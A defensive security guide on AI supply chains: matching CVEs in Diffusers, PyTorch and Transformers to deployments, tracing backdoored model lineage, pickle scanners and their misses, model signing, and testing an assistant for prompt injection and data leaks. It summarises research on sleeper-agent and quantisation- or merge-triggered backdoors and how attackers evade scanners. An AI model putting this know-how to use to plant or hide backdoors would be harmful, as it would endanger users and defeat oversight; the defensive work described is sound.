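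Teams can test their scanner for this blind spot by adding `pkg:pypi/ray@2.9.0` to a trial SBOM, scanning it with their usual settings, and looking for CVE-2023-48022. If the CVE is missing, they should run a second scan with the filters off, limited to AI software and vector databases, and have someone review the results once a month. The results will include some irrelevant entries, but they cover few enough packages for a person to read through.

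### A minimum set of subscriptions

Most organisations need only a few sources, as long as someone is responsible for each. The set below would suit the appliance company and is free, though it takes time to use.

1. **OSV, daily and automatically, using the SBOM.** This covers the loader, the serving software and many vector databases. GitHub's alerts are a reasonable substitute if all the code is on GitHub, but they won't cover a package that someone installed on a server by hand.
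2. **The KEV catalog, daily and automatically.** It is short, and a match should interrupt someone's day.
3. **Notices from every supplier whose product the company runs or calls.** For the assistant this means Anthropic's deprecation and news pages, and the security advisories for vLLM and PostgreSQL. They should go to a shared mailbox, since a person on holiday doesn't read email.
4. **The repository page of each downloaded model and adapter, weekly.** A script can compare the latest commit with the one in the inventory and fetch the scan results for the files. Someone should then read any new discussion or change to the model card, where a warning is most likely to appear.
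5. **The CVE list, weekly, filtered by name.** Useful search terms are the hosted products the company uses, the names and publishers of its models, and the weakness classes CWE-1426 and CWE-1427. This would catch EchoLeak, which OSV's package entries leave out.

ATLAS is worth a regular review by whoever plans security tests, perhaps once a quarter, and AVID and the AI Incident Database are worth searching when the company chooses a new model. None of the three needs a daily alert. A company whose scanner depends on the NVD can keep that scanner, as long as it also uses OSV.

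The fourth item takes the most work and produces the fewest results. With three downloaded models and adapters, it takes a few minutes a week. A company with 300 would have to automate nearly all of it, and would probably read discussions only for models that handle private data or can use tools.

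## Matching an advisory to the models and systems it affects

The Starlette flaw was in the library and the attack came in a web request, so the company only had to compare its installed version with the affected range. A flaw in a model loader is also in the library, but the attack arrives in a model's files. A company that opens only its own models can run a vulnerable loader without harm, while a company that downloads models from elsewhere could be compromised by opening a malicious one with the same version. A version match therefore identifies installations to check.

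### Three conditions for exposure to a loader flaw

An installation is exposed only if all of these are true:

- The loader is an affected version, and any other package that the flaw depends on is present.
- An attacker can influence the files it reads. The attacker might be the model's publisher, someone who has taken over the publisher's account, or someone who can write to the company's own storage.
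- A server, or a person with a notebook, loads those files in the way the advisory describes.

The SBOM lists the versions, and the model's record shows who published the files. Finding out how a program loads them usually requires checking its code or settings. Pinning a model to one commit doesn't help if its files were already malicious when the company downloaded them.

### CVE-2026-44513 in Diffusers

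Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for diffusion models, which mostly generate images. It is supposed to run Python files from a model's repository only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. GitHub's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) explains how such code could run without that permission. The developers had put the check in the function that downloads a repository, but it belonged where the library loads a Python file.

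The check could therefore fail if a user took a model from one repository and a custom pipeline (the program that runs the model's steps) from another, because the library checked the wrong repository's file list. If the model was already in a local folder, the check didn't run because nothing was downloaded, whether the Python files came from another repository or from the folder itself.

In the local-folder case, keeping a local copy switched off the check, even though it is otherwise good practice. Version 0.38.0 moved the check into the code that all these routes share.

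Suppose the appliance company's marketing team also generates product pictures, and a search finds five installations of Diffusers.

| Installation | Affected version | Attacker can influence the files | Loads them in an affected way | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook with a public model and a stranger's custom pipeline, 0.37.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Picture server with a downloaded folder that includes Python components, 0.37.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
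| Picture server with the company's own model, in a folder that two engineers can change, 0.37.1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Text server whose container image happens to include Diffusers, 0.37.1 | Yes | No diffusion model to influence | No | No |
| Notebook with a stranger's custom pipeline, 0.38.0 | No | Yes | No | No |

Matching by version flags four of the five systems, and two of those four are exposed. The other two still need the upgrade eventually, because an employee could load a model from an unknown source on them at any time.

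Whether a version matches depends on which record a tool reads. The affected range in OSV's *Diffusers* (2026) runs up to 0.38.0, but its list of individual versions stops at 0.16.0. A tool that checked only the list would report all five installations as unaffected. GCVE's *PYSEC-2026-40*, a copy of the Python community's entry for the same flaw, lists versions up to 0.37.1.

A CPE name may not be specific enough to match an advisory to a container image. The CVE Program's *Diffusers* (2026) record includes Red Hat's assessment of 16 of its AI images, of which 13 are affected and three are not. Six of the 16 belong to the AI Inference Server and share one CPE name, although four are affected and two are not, so a tool that matches by CPE can't tell them apart. A person reading quickly might also confuse the unaffected `rhaiis/vllm-cuda-rhel9` with the affected `rhaii/vllm-cuda-rhel9`, because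 the names differ by one letter.

In July a related flaw in the same check received its own identifier. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) lists the same fixed version, 0.38.0, and the same status for each image. A team that had upgraded in May only had to record that the new match was already fixed.

### CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch

PyTorch's documentation described loading pickle files in restricted mode (`weights_only=True`) as safe, according to GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025). The researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a crafted file could still run commands in version 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

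This case is harder to match than the Diffusers one because the people at risk had followed the advice. A team that had recorded "restricted mode on" would reasonably have concluded that malicious pickle files could not harm it. After April 2025, the team also needed to know its PyTorch version to judge whether it could rely on that setting.

The developers of vLLM had also relied on the restricted mode to fix an earlier flaw. According to their later advisory, which the security company Corgea reproduces, that fix did not work with PyTorch before 2.6.0, and a standard installation of vLLM came with 2.5.1. Teams that had closed the vLLM finding had to reopen it, although nothing in vLLM had changed. Some advisories state such a dependency outright. GitLab lists a flaw in Transformers' training code that matters only with PyTorch below 2.6, so a tool has to check the versions of both packages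 to match it correctly.

An advisory and an SBOM can also use different names for the same package. The CPE name in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) is `linuxfoundation:pytorch`, but the package in Python's public index is `torch`, so searching an SBOM for "pytorch" can miss it.

Upgrading PyTorch to 2.6.0 is no longer enough. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), published in January, describes another flaw in the restricted mode that lets a crafted file corrupt memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the distribution's PyTorch 2.6.0 package as vulnerable.

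The support assistant runs PyTorch 2.8.0, which has the 2025 fix but not the 2026 one. Its German adapter is a pickle file that a stranger uploaded in April 2026, three months after the flaw became public. The main server loads the file whenever it starts. All three conditions hold, so the main server is exposed. The smaller server doesn't load the adapter and is exposed only if its quantised copy is also a pickle file.

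### The same pattern in Transformers

The 2026 flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, also let a model run code that the user had not allowed. This time the attack was in the model's configuration file, so storing the weights in safetensors gave no protection. GitLab's entry covers every version before 5.3.0. But *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection*, by Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, reports that only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x are exploitable, and only if the optional `kernels` package is installed.

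Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions of Transformers during the six months before the fix, and about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. If downloads roughly track installations, fewer than one in a hundred vulnerable copies had the package. Pluto Security argues that these copies were concentrated on servers with graphics processors, where the most valuable credentials tend to be. That is plausible, and a good reason to look for `kernels` there first, but a team that matched on version alone would still have had far more false alarms than real findings.

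The fixed version came out on 4 March, but the CVE did not come out until 24 May. A team that upgraded only when its scanner found a match would have stayed exposed for those 81 days.

An advisory's version range can also be too narrow. OSV's *Hugging Face Transformers GLM4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists only version 4.57.1 and no fix. A tool will flag 4.57.1 and clear 4.57.3, although nothing in the record suggests that anyone fixed the flaw between those versions. Most likely, the finder tested only one version. When an advisory lists a single affected version and no fix, the team should treat neighbouring versions as unresolved.

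### An advisory about a model

Now suppose a researcher reports a backdoor in the weights of the assistant's base model, `example-lab/base-8b`, and publishes the affected commit and the hash of the weight file.

The company should first compare its file hashes with those in the advisory, or compare commits if the advisory has no hash. A matching name is a reason to investigate further, but it isn't enough to show that the advisory applies.

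This comparison finds only the base model. Adapters and fine-tuned, merged or quantised copies have different hashes, so the company has to find them through their lineage. A quantised model is much like code copied from another project. CISA recommends that developers record such code as a named fork that depends on the original, because this makes vulnerabilities easier to trace.

The search should start from each model the company runs and go up through its parents. A search down from the affected model through the inventory would miss any copy whose immediate parent the company never downloaded. Because merges mean that lineage is no longer a simple tree, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* notes, the search also has to record which models it has already checked.

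```text
for each model M that the organisation runs:
    to_check = [M];  seen = [];  result = "no match"
    while to_check is not empty:
        X = remove one model from to_check
        if X is in seen: skip it
        add X to seen
        if a file hash or exact commit of X is in the advisory:
            result = "candidate";  stop checking M
        if any of X's parents may be missing from its record:
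            result = "unknown"
        add X's known parents to to_check
    report M, its result and every deployment that loads it
```

A parent here is any model that contributed weights: the original of a quantised copy, the starting point of a fine-tuned model, or each model in a merge. An adapter's parents are the base model its author trained it on and the base model the company runs it on. A model trained from scratch has no parents, and its record should include this, or the search will return "unknown".

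If a deployment is one combination of weights running on one server, the search gives this result for the assistant:

| Model | Path | Result | Affected deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its own hash | Candidate | 1: alone on the main server, as the fallback for the hosted model |
| In-house adapter | Adapter → base | Candidate | 1: with the base on the main server |
| German adapter | Adapter → base | Candidate | 1: with the base on the main server |
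| Quantised copy | Copy → base | Candidate | 1: on the smaller server |
| Embedding model | Trained from scratch by Example Lab | No match | 0 |

One matching hash identifies four deployments on two servers. The hosted Claude model is not in the table because the company can only ask the provider about it.

The search runs from a model to the copies made from it, because a flaw in a copy does not affect the original. If the advisory concerned the volunteer's quantised copy, as in the earlier example of the backdoor that prints fetched documents, the same procedure would find one deployment, on the smaller server, and would clear the base model.

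### Errors from missing lineage and loose names

If the volunteer had not named the base model, the search would have returned "unknown" for the quantised copy, and a tool that reported only candidates would have left it out. The company might then have shut down the main server as a precaution, sending all its customers to the smaller server, which had the same backdoor. The report therefore needs to include unknown results, and someone has to follow them up.

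*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) extracted parent models from Hugging Face repositories and found that some publishers name the parent only in the configuration file and others only in the model card, so a search that reads just one of the two will miss some parents. When both files named a parent, they agreed.

If neither file helps, a model's behaviour may offer a clue to its ancestry. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared 13 public image models and five merges whose ancestry was known, using the same 400 captions for each. Across all 153 pairs of models, the distance between their fingerprints had a rank correlation of 0.46 with their distance in the family tree, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Such a method could suggest which parent to investigate, but it is too weak to show that a model is unaffected, and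 language models may behave differently.

Searching by name to cover the gaps can miss affected systems and flag unaffected ones. A search of the company's inventory for "example-lab" finds the affected base model, but also the embedding model, `example-lab/embed-small`, which is unaffected. It misses the German adapter, whose name begins with `hanna-k`, as well as the in-house adapter and the volunteer's copy. A search for "base-8b" adds the German adapter, but in a larger inventory it would also return any other publisher's model of that name and every earlier commit of this one. Name searches are useful for finding records to read, as long as nobody counts the hits as affected systems.

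### Whether a derived model inherits the flaw

The search finds models that may be affected, because further training or rounding can weaken a backdoor. How much the backdoor weakens depends heavily on how the attacker made it.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning in three small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model to refuse to answer when a trigger appeared at the end of a film review. Then they fine-tuned it as an unsuspecting user might, first on clean reviews and then on programming and arithmetic. One kind of trigger, optimised only to work at release, worked every time at first and 15 to 29 per cent of the time after both rounds. Another, designed so that ordinary training would reinforce it, still worked 99 or 100 per cent of the time.

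The experimenters got the higher figure when they mixed some clean reviews into the later round so that the model would not forget its original task. Without those reviews, the success rate fell to 67 per cent in the one model they tested this way, and that model also got worse at judging reviews. A user who tries to preserve a model's abilities may therefore preserve its backdoor too. These models are tiny by current standards, and the numbers might not hold for an 8-billion-parameter model.

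*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. The backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The fine-tuned model sorted articles with 91.55 per cent accuracy, against 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the backdoor.

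Adapters are probably worse than full fine-tuning at removing a backdoor, because they leave all the base weights unchanged. Cui and colleagues did not test adapters, but the durable backdoor kept working every time they froze part of the model during the later training. The appliance company should assume that its in-house adapter has not removed any backdoor from the base model.

An adapter can also contain its own backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that combines a backdoored adapter with a useful public one, without further training. The combined adapter kept both the backdoor and the useful behaviour, and its accuracy on the useful task changed by no more than about one percentage point. The German adapter could have been made this way even if the base model is clean, so its record should name any adapters that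 went into it.

There is less evidence on whether ordinary backdoors survive quantisation than on backdoors that quantisation activates. Rounding is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, so an ordinary backdoor will probably survive it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) demonstrates backdoors that appear only after quantisation. Its translation models never confused friend and foe in tests at 16 bits, but did so up to 85.02 per cent of the time once quantised. The effect varied with the quantisation scheme and the model's architecture, not just the number of bits. A clean test of one 4-bit copy is therefore weak evidence that a 4-bit copy made by a different method is also clean.

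Merging can also pass on a backdoor. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) cites earlier attacks on image and language models that still succeeded at high rates after merging. Some flaws appear only in the merged model. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes previous work in which several apparently harmless models formed a backdoored one, though mostly in classifiers or with fixed outputs. A lineage search that starts from an advisory about a parent can't find such a flaw, because each parent looks clean by itself.

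The evidence is mixed on whether jailbreaks developed on a base model also work on models fine-tuned from it. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that they worked better on the fine-tuned models than on unrelated ones. But in *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), a standard attack developed on a model that handles images and text stopped working after the whole model was fine-tuned.

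This is enough to treat all four of the assistant's deployments as affected until tests show otherwise. It would be less certain that a heavily fine-tuned descendant was affected.

### Recording "not affected" in a VEX statement

A team that has worked out why a match does not matter should record the reason, or it will repeat the work at the next scan. It can do this in a VEX statement, which gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. "Not affected" needs a reason, and the five standard reasons suit loader flaws fairly well.

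| Standard reason | AI case | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The component is not present | The embedding model, which shares only a publisher with the backdoored base | File hashes and a complete lineage |
| The vulnerable code is not present | An older PyTorch package to which a Linux distribution has added the fix | The full package version and the distribution's notice |
| The vulnerable code never runs | Diffusers in an image that serves only text | A search of the code and start-up settings |
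| An attacker can't control the vulnerable code | Diffusers that loads only the company's own models | The list of accounts that can change the model folder |
| A built-in protection already blocks the attack | A server that rejects every pickle file before PyTorch opens it | A test with a harmless pickle file |

Suppliers' statements are often less specific. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434* states that the PyTorch flaw affects none of its currently supported products, but that this may change. For the Diffusers flaws, Red Hat's lists give a status for each image but no reason, so a customer who installs extra packages on an "unaffected" image can't tell whether that status still applies. The customer will also need to write some statements itself, because it knows things the supplier doesn't, such as whether anyone loads diffusion models on an "affected" image.

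CycloneDX has its own, longer list of reasons, including one for a missing dependency. This fits the Transformers flaw well. Suppose that the assistant includes Transformers 4.57.3 but not `kernels`:

```json
{
  "vulnerabilities": [{
    "id": "CVE-2026-4372",
    "affects": [{ "ref": "transformers" }],
    "analysis": {
      "state": "not_affected",
      "justification": "requires_dependency",
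      "detail": "The flaw needs the kernels package, which neither server has. Checked in the running containers on 1 December 2026. Check again after every image rebuild."
    }
  }]
}
```

The last sentence of the detail matters because the reason can stop being true. An engineer might install Transformers with all its optional packages, including `kernels`. The vLLM case shows that a flaw in another component can have the same effect, so a statement that relies on a protection should name the component that provides it.

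A statement about a model should identify it by purl, commit and file hash. If the flaw has no CVE, the company can use the researcher's reference number or assign its own. The company can give "the component is not present" as a reason only if every model in the lineage is known and none is the affected model.

None of the five reasons fits a derived model that may have lost a backdoor through fine-tuning. "The vulnerable code is not present" comes closest, but weights have no line of code whose absence someone could confirm. Even if the trigger fails in 50 attempts, another wording might still work. The company should leave such a model at "under investigation", record the tests and results in the detail field, and mark it "affected" as soon as the trigger works once.

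## Testing for flaws that no advisory covers

The appliance company has to test most of its AI assets itself, because nobody will publish advisories for them. A researcher can publish the hash of a backdoored model so the company can look for it, but nobody outside the company knows its system prompt or its support tickets, and the author of the German adapter has no obligation to warn anyone about flaws. The company has to test model files before using them, because a malicious file does its damage the first time someone loads it. It also has to retest hosted models after approving them, because they can change months later.

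The table gives a reasonable timetable. Intake is when the company first accepts an asset, before anyone runs it. Deployment is when an asset, or a change to it, goes live.

| Check | At intake | At deployment | On a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of model files | Every file, before anyone loads it | | All stored files, after each scanner update |
| Signatures and hashes | Publisher's signature, if there is one | Just before each load | |
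| Behaviour of the model | Attack suite and comparison with the base model | Again, with the real prompt, adapter and precision | Weekly for hosted models |
| Injection tests | | After any change to prompt, model or tools | Monthly |
| Permission checks | | After any change to tools or accounts | Daily, automatically |
| Planted documents | | When a new ingestion path opens | Monthly |

### How scanners inspect a pickle file

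A pickle file can call functions as it loads, so a scanner has to identify those functions without loading the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes how to do this with a standard Python module that lists the file's instructions without executing them. The scanner picks out the instructions that import or call functions and checks the imported names. It flags any name that is on a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, such as those that run operating-system commands, or any name that is missing from an allowlist of functions known to be harmless.

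*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies three open-source scanners: ModelScan uses a denylist, Fickling uses an allowlist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs, uses both.

Both kinds of list are limited because a function's name does not show what the file uses the function for. Python's `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. Many harmless image-recognition models need it to rebuild themselves, but an attacker can use it too. A scanner that flags `getattr` will raise false alarms on all those models, and one that ignores it will miss some attacks.

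Two newer tools examine how the file uses the function. Qin and colleagues' DITTO traces each imported function through the file without running it, then asks a language model whether the use looks like ordinary model loading. ModelShield, described in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), loads and runs the model in a separate process and records its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or network connection. This shows what the model actually does, but it means running code that may be malicious, so it belongs on a machine with no sensitive data.

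### What Hugging Face runs and displays

Hugging Face scans every file at each commit, according to its *Malware Scanning*. It runs the antivirus program ClamAV and its own check of pickle imports, and lists the imports next to the file. ClamAV used to be of little help with pickle files, but Cisco has since given it the ability to detect malicious code in common model formats. The hub also displays results from Protect AI, JFrog and VirusTotal, which announced the integration in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025).

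*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that when the scanners disagree, the hub shows the most severe label. One scanner can then catch what another misses, but their false alarms also add up. In the paper's tests, two of the outside scanners flagged harmless Keras models only because they contained a layer with custom code.

A file without a label has not passed a scan; it may still be waiting for one, or the scan may have failed. Qin and colleagues identified 9,544 pickle-based model files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and 685 of them, about 7 per cent, had no valid scan result.

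Labels also help only people who see them. In an early test by Protect AI, a script that downloaded and loaded a flagged model received no warning. A company's download script should therefore look up the scan results and stop if any are missing.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, from April 2025, appears to give the most recent hub-wide count, 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues. Protect AI flags any code that could run, whatever its purpose, and one model can have many issues, so this is not a count of attacks. The newer sample from Qin and colleagues gives a better idea of what a user sees. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result, the hub labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 unsafe files by hand and found nothing malicious. The sample contains only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, so malicious files were probably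 rarer in it than on the hub as a whole.

### Measured misses and false alarms

Ali and Case tested five scanners on an existing collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. They then used ModelShield to scan 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in the spring of 2026, found 41 malicious ones, and ran the other four scanners on those.

| Scanner | Caught, of 84 malicious | Wrongly flagged, of 252 harmless | Caught, of 41 found on the hub |
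|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

ModelScan caught 89 per cent of the malicious files in the existing collection but 29 per cent of those from the hub. A scanner's good score on well-known samples is therefore weak evidence that it will catch malicious new uploads. Fickling caught a larger share of the malicious files from the hub than of those in the collection, because it could not read the packaging of many files in the collection.

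Ali and Case used ModelShield to find the 41 models, so its score of 41 out of 41 on them is not a detection rate. Its 37 misses in the collection are more informative. In 23 of them, the code ran but did nothing harmful, often just printing a message. Others needed Windows or a missing package. Malicious code that activates only on a particular machine would escape detection in the same way, so a clean run shows only that nothing harmful happened during that run.

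DITTO has the best published figures. It caught all 92 malicious files in a benchmark that its developers assembled, and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the 959 harmless ones. PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7 per cent of the harmless files it managed to scan. But DITTO's accuracy depends on its language model. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. ModelScan failed to scan a fifth of the benchmark, and a script that treats a missing result as a pass would let those files in.

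One of the 41 models from the hub opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. It was available for three days and was downloaded 108 times before ModelShield found it. None of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Its page described a language model that should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes, so comparing the file size with the model's stated size would have exposed it.

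Scanners also have vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2026-53874 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in PickleScan before version 1.0.1 that let malicious code go undetected. The CNA rated it 9.3 out of 10. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) covers an earlier flaw that affected PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scan. A second scanner may not catch what the first misses if both have the same flaw. The GitLab entry uses a GitHub identifier, so a team that follows only CVE numbers could overlook it.

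The company should list its scanner in the SBOM like any other program. When a flaw of this kind appears, the company should upgrade the scanner and rescan every file that the old version passed, because those clean results may be wrong.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company scans 100,000 model files, of which 0.1 per cent are malicious. The scanner catches 95 per cent of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

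- malicious files: 100, of which it catches 95
- harmless files: 99,900, of which it flags 999
- share of alarms that are real: 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7 per cent

Although the scanner classifies about 99 per cent of the files correctly, more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Harmless files are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than real ones. DITTO's measured rates would give 100 real alarms and 699 false ones, so only about one in eight would be real.

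Scanners can perform worse in practice. Ali and Case ran the four conventional scanners on 10,000 models from the hub. Together they flagged 565 models, of which eight (1.4 per cent) were malicious. Staff who review alarms like these will soon expect them to be false, and may approve a malicious model.

In the same calculation, five of the 98,906 files that pass are malicious, or about one in 20,000. That rate assumes the scanners miss files at random, so it does not apply to a targeted attack. Someone targeting the company can run the public scanners on a malicious file before uploading it, and will send one that passes. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports a similar test, in which the hub did not detect a malicious file.

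Restricting file formats helps more than improving the scanner. Suppose 90,000 of the files are safetensors, which contain no executable code, and all 100 malicious files are among the 10,000 pickles. If the scanner raises false alarms at the same rate on both formats, scanning only the pickles produces 95 real alarms and 99 false ones, so about half the alarms are real.

That is probably too hopeful, because safetensors files contain little that a scanner would flag. If all 999 false alarms were on pickles, leaving out the safetensors files removes none of them. The company gains by refusing every pickle except the 200 it can't get in another format. It should then expect two malicious files and about 20 false alarms. The share of real alarms is still under 9 per cent, but one person can check 22 alarms carefully, which isn't possible with 1,094.

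For the support assistant, this means asking the German adapter's author for a safetensors version, or converting the file on an isolated machine. An adapter is a few tables of numbers, so conversion is easy. The converted file has a new hash and needs its own record that lists the original as its parent.

### What a signature proves

Besides scanning a file for bad content, a team can check its signature, which shows who released the file and whether anyone has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common signing format that works for any type of model.

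1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
3. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key and checks that it belongs to the expected publisher.
4. It recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. If one differs, verification fails.

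Whoever runs the last two steps has to tell the program which signer to expect, because anyone can sign a file. An attacker who replaces a model can attach their own valid signature, and only comparing the signer with the expected name reveals the switch. The comparison would also protect against takeovers of abandoned Hugging Face account names, since the new owner does not have the old owner's key.

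The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends this format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises users to verify a model after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory, because someone could alter the files in between. It also sets out three levels of maturity:

- **Basic integrity.** The publisher signs the model's files. The company can confirm that its base model is the one Example Lab released.
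- **Signature chaining and lineage.** The signature on a derived model refers to the signed model it came from. This would have settled which base commit the German adapter's author used, which the company had to infer.
- **Structured attestations and policy.** The publisher also signs statements about training data or test scores, and the company's systems enforce rules on them automatically, for instance by refusing models trained on data it does not trust.

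A signature does not show that a model is safe, and the volunteer's backdoored copy could have carried a valid one. CoSAI says that signing guarantees neither performance nor robustness. A signed test score likewise proves who claimed the score, but not that it is true, though a publisher caught in a false claim can't deny having made it. Someone who steals the publisher's key can sign anything in the publisher's name, which is one reason to use certificates that expire quickly.

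Few of the assistant's models are likely to have a publisher's signature. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its own catalogue since March 2025, but IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental, and hobbyists have little reason to sign their models. The company can get much of the benefit by signing its own approved copies. After the German adapter passes intake, the security team signs the tested files, and the server loads only files with that signature. If an engineer then downloads a newer version straight to the server, it will not load.

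### Testing what the weights do

A red-team suite tests how a model answers, which file scans and signatures cannot do. It runs a set of attack prompts and counts how often the model does something it should not. Because answers to the same prompt vary, each prompt needs several attempts. An attack that works three times in ten has a 70 per cent chance of failing on a single attempt, but only about a 3 per cent chance of failing on all of ten attempts (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028).

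A test suite that produces no failures still gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. After *n* independent attempts without a failure, that rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, so 300 clean attempts suggest a rate under 1 per cent. The limit applies only to inputs like those in the suite, so it does not cover a backdoor, whose trigger the suite almost certainly does not contain.

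Backdoors can have ordinary triggers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier experiments with "sleeper agents", models that behaved well in evaluation but harmfully when, for example, a certain year appeared in the system prompt. Such models pass standard safety tests, so the company should at least run its test suite with the real system prompt and several dates, including future ones. It can't test every possible trigger.

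Some detectors try to recover the trigger from the model itself. A scanner from Microsoft has the model generate text, which may repeat examples from its poisoned training data, then looks for recurring phrases that change the model's behaviour. It found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That is a good result when the trigger is undisclosed, but with only 13 clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five. The test also covered only backdoors with fixed triggers and fixed outputs.

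The method has much less evidence to use when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to Harry Potter.

A company that has the base model can compare it with the fine-tuned one to look for a backdoor. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, trained a small model, Gemma 3 270M, to write code that sent web requests to a different site when a secret phrase appeared. A script summarised the weight changes on one page, and a language model read that page and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

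Reading the weights found none of the 48 backdoored adapters. A method that needs less compute found 41 of them. It ran the base and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that the fine-tuned one had made more likely, without knowing the trigger. It also found 46 of 47 fully fine-tuned models, so reading the weights had no clear advantage there either. The weight-reading method missed all 12 models with a subtler backdoor, which changed a single character of the site's name. Bulut did not test the weight-reading method against an attacker who knew about it.

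A detector's error rate can also depend on how a model was trained. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) at first flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight change removed both false alarms. A company usually doesn't know how a stranger trained an adapter, so it should investigate an alarm before rejecting the adapter.

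These results suggest different tests for the assistant's models. To test the German adapter, the company can ask the base model a few hundred ordinary German questions with and without the adapter, and have someone examine differences in links, refusals and tool calls. It can compare the quantised copy with the original in the same way. The base model has no trusted parent model to compare with, so the company has to rely on the suite, trigger scanners and limits on what the model can reach. The company can only send prompts to the hosted model, but running the same suite weekly will show whether the answers have changed even though the model's name hasn't.

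### Testing prompts and vector stores

Microsoft's scanner, like any other test of the weights, does not inspect a model's external memory. Testing the prompt, tools and vector store requires testing the whole assistant, preferably on a separate copy with two invented customers, A and B.

**Injection tests** plant an instruction wherever outside text can enter, such as a customer's message, a support ticket or an uploaded manual. The first instruction can be harmless, such as telling the model to end its answer with an unusual code word. A program can then count the answers that contain the word. A match shows that the model followed planted text, but most models do this sometimes, so the tester should then try for a result that matters, such as a refund above €50 or details of another customer's order.

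The test record should include the number of attempts and successes, because "injection failed" could describe one attempt or 500. It should also include the versions of the prompt and model.

**Permission checks bypass the model.** The tester calls each tool directly with customer A's session and requests something A should not have. The result is the same every time, so one attempt per rule is enough and the check can run daily. This is also the more important test, because if the order tool refuses to return customer B's orders, no injection can make it do so. The company's records already show that `get_order` can read every customer's orders, so this check will fail.

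**Planted documents** test the search filter and the ingestion path. The tester submits a ticket containing a unique phrase as customer A, waits for the nightly import, and asks about it as customer B. The tester then checks the log of passages retrieved for B, because the model may have received A's ticket without repeating it. If the phrase is in those passages, the filter has failed, even if the phrase didn't appear in the answer.

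The tester can also use the same ticket to test deletion, by removing it from the help desk and checking the next day whether the vector store still returns it. Planted documents should contain no real data and should be marked as tests in the manifest, so that colleagues don't investigate them as a real attack.

### Turning results into findings

A CVE number lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same name, and the company needs an equivalent for flaws that only it knows about. Otherwise, the same flaw may appear as an "order problem" in the machine-learning team's spreadsheet and a "privacy bug" in the support team's. The company can number its findings in a series such as `ACO-2026-0014`. It should never reuse a number, and it should avoid the prefix "CVE" because other tools would try to look the number up.

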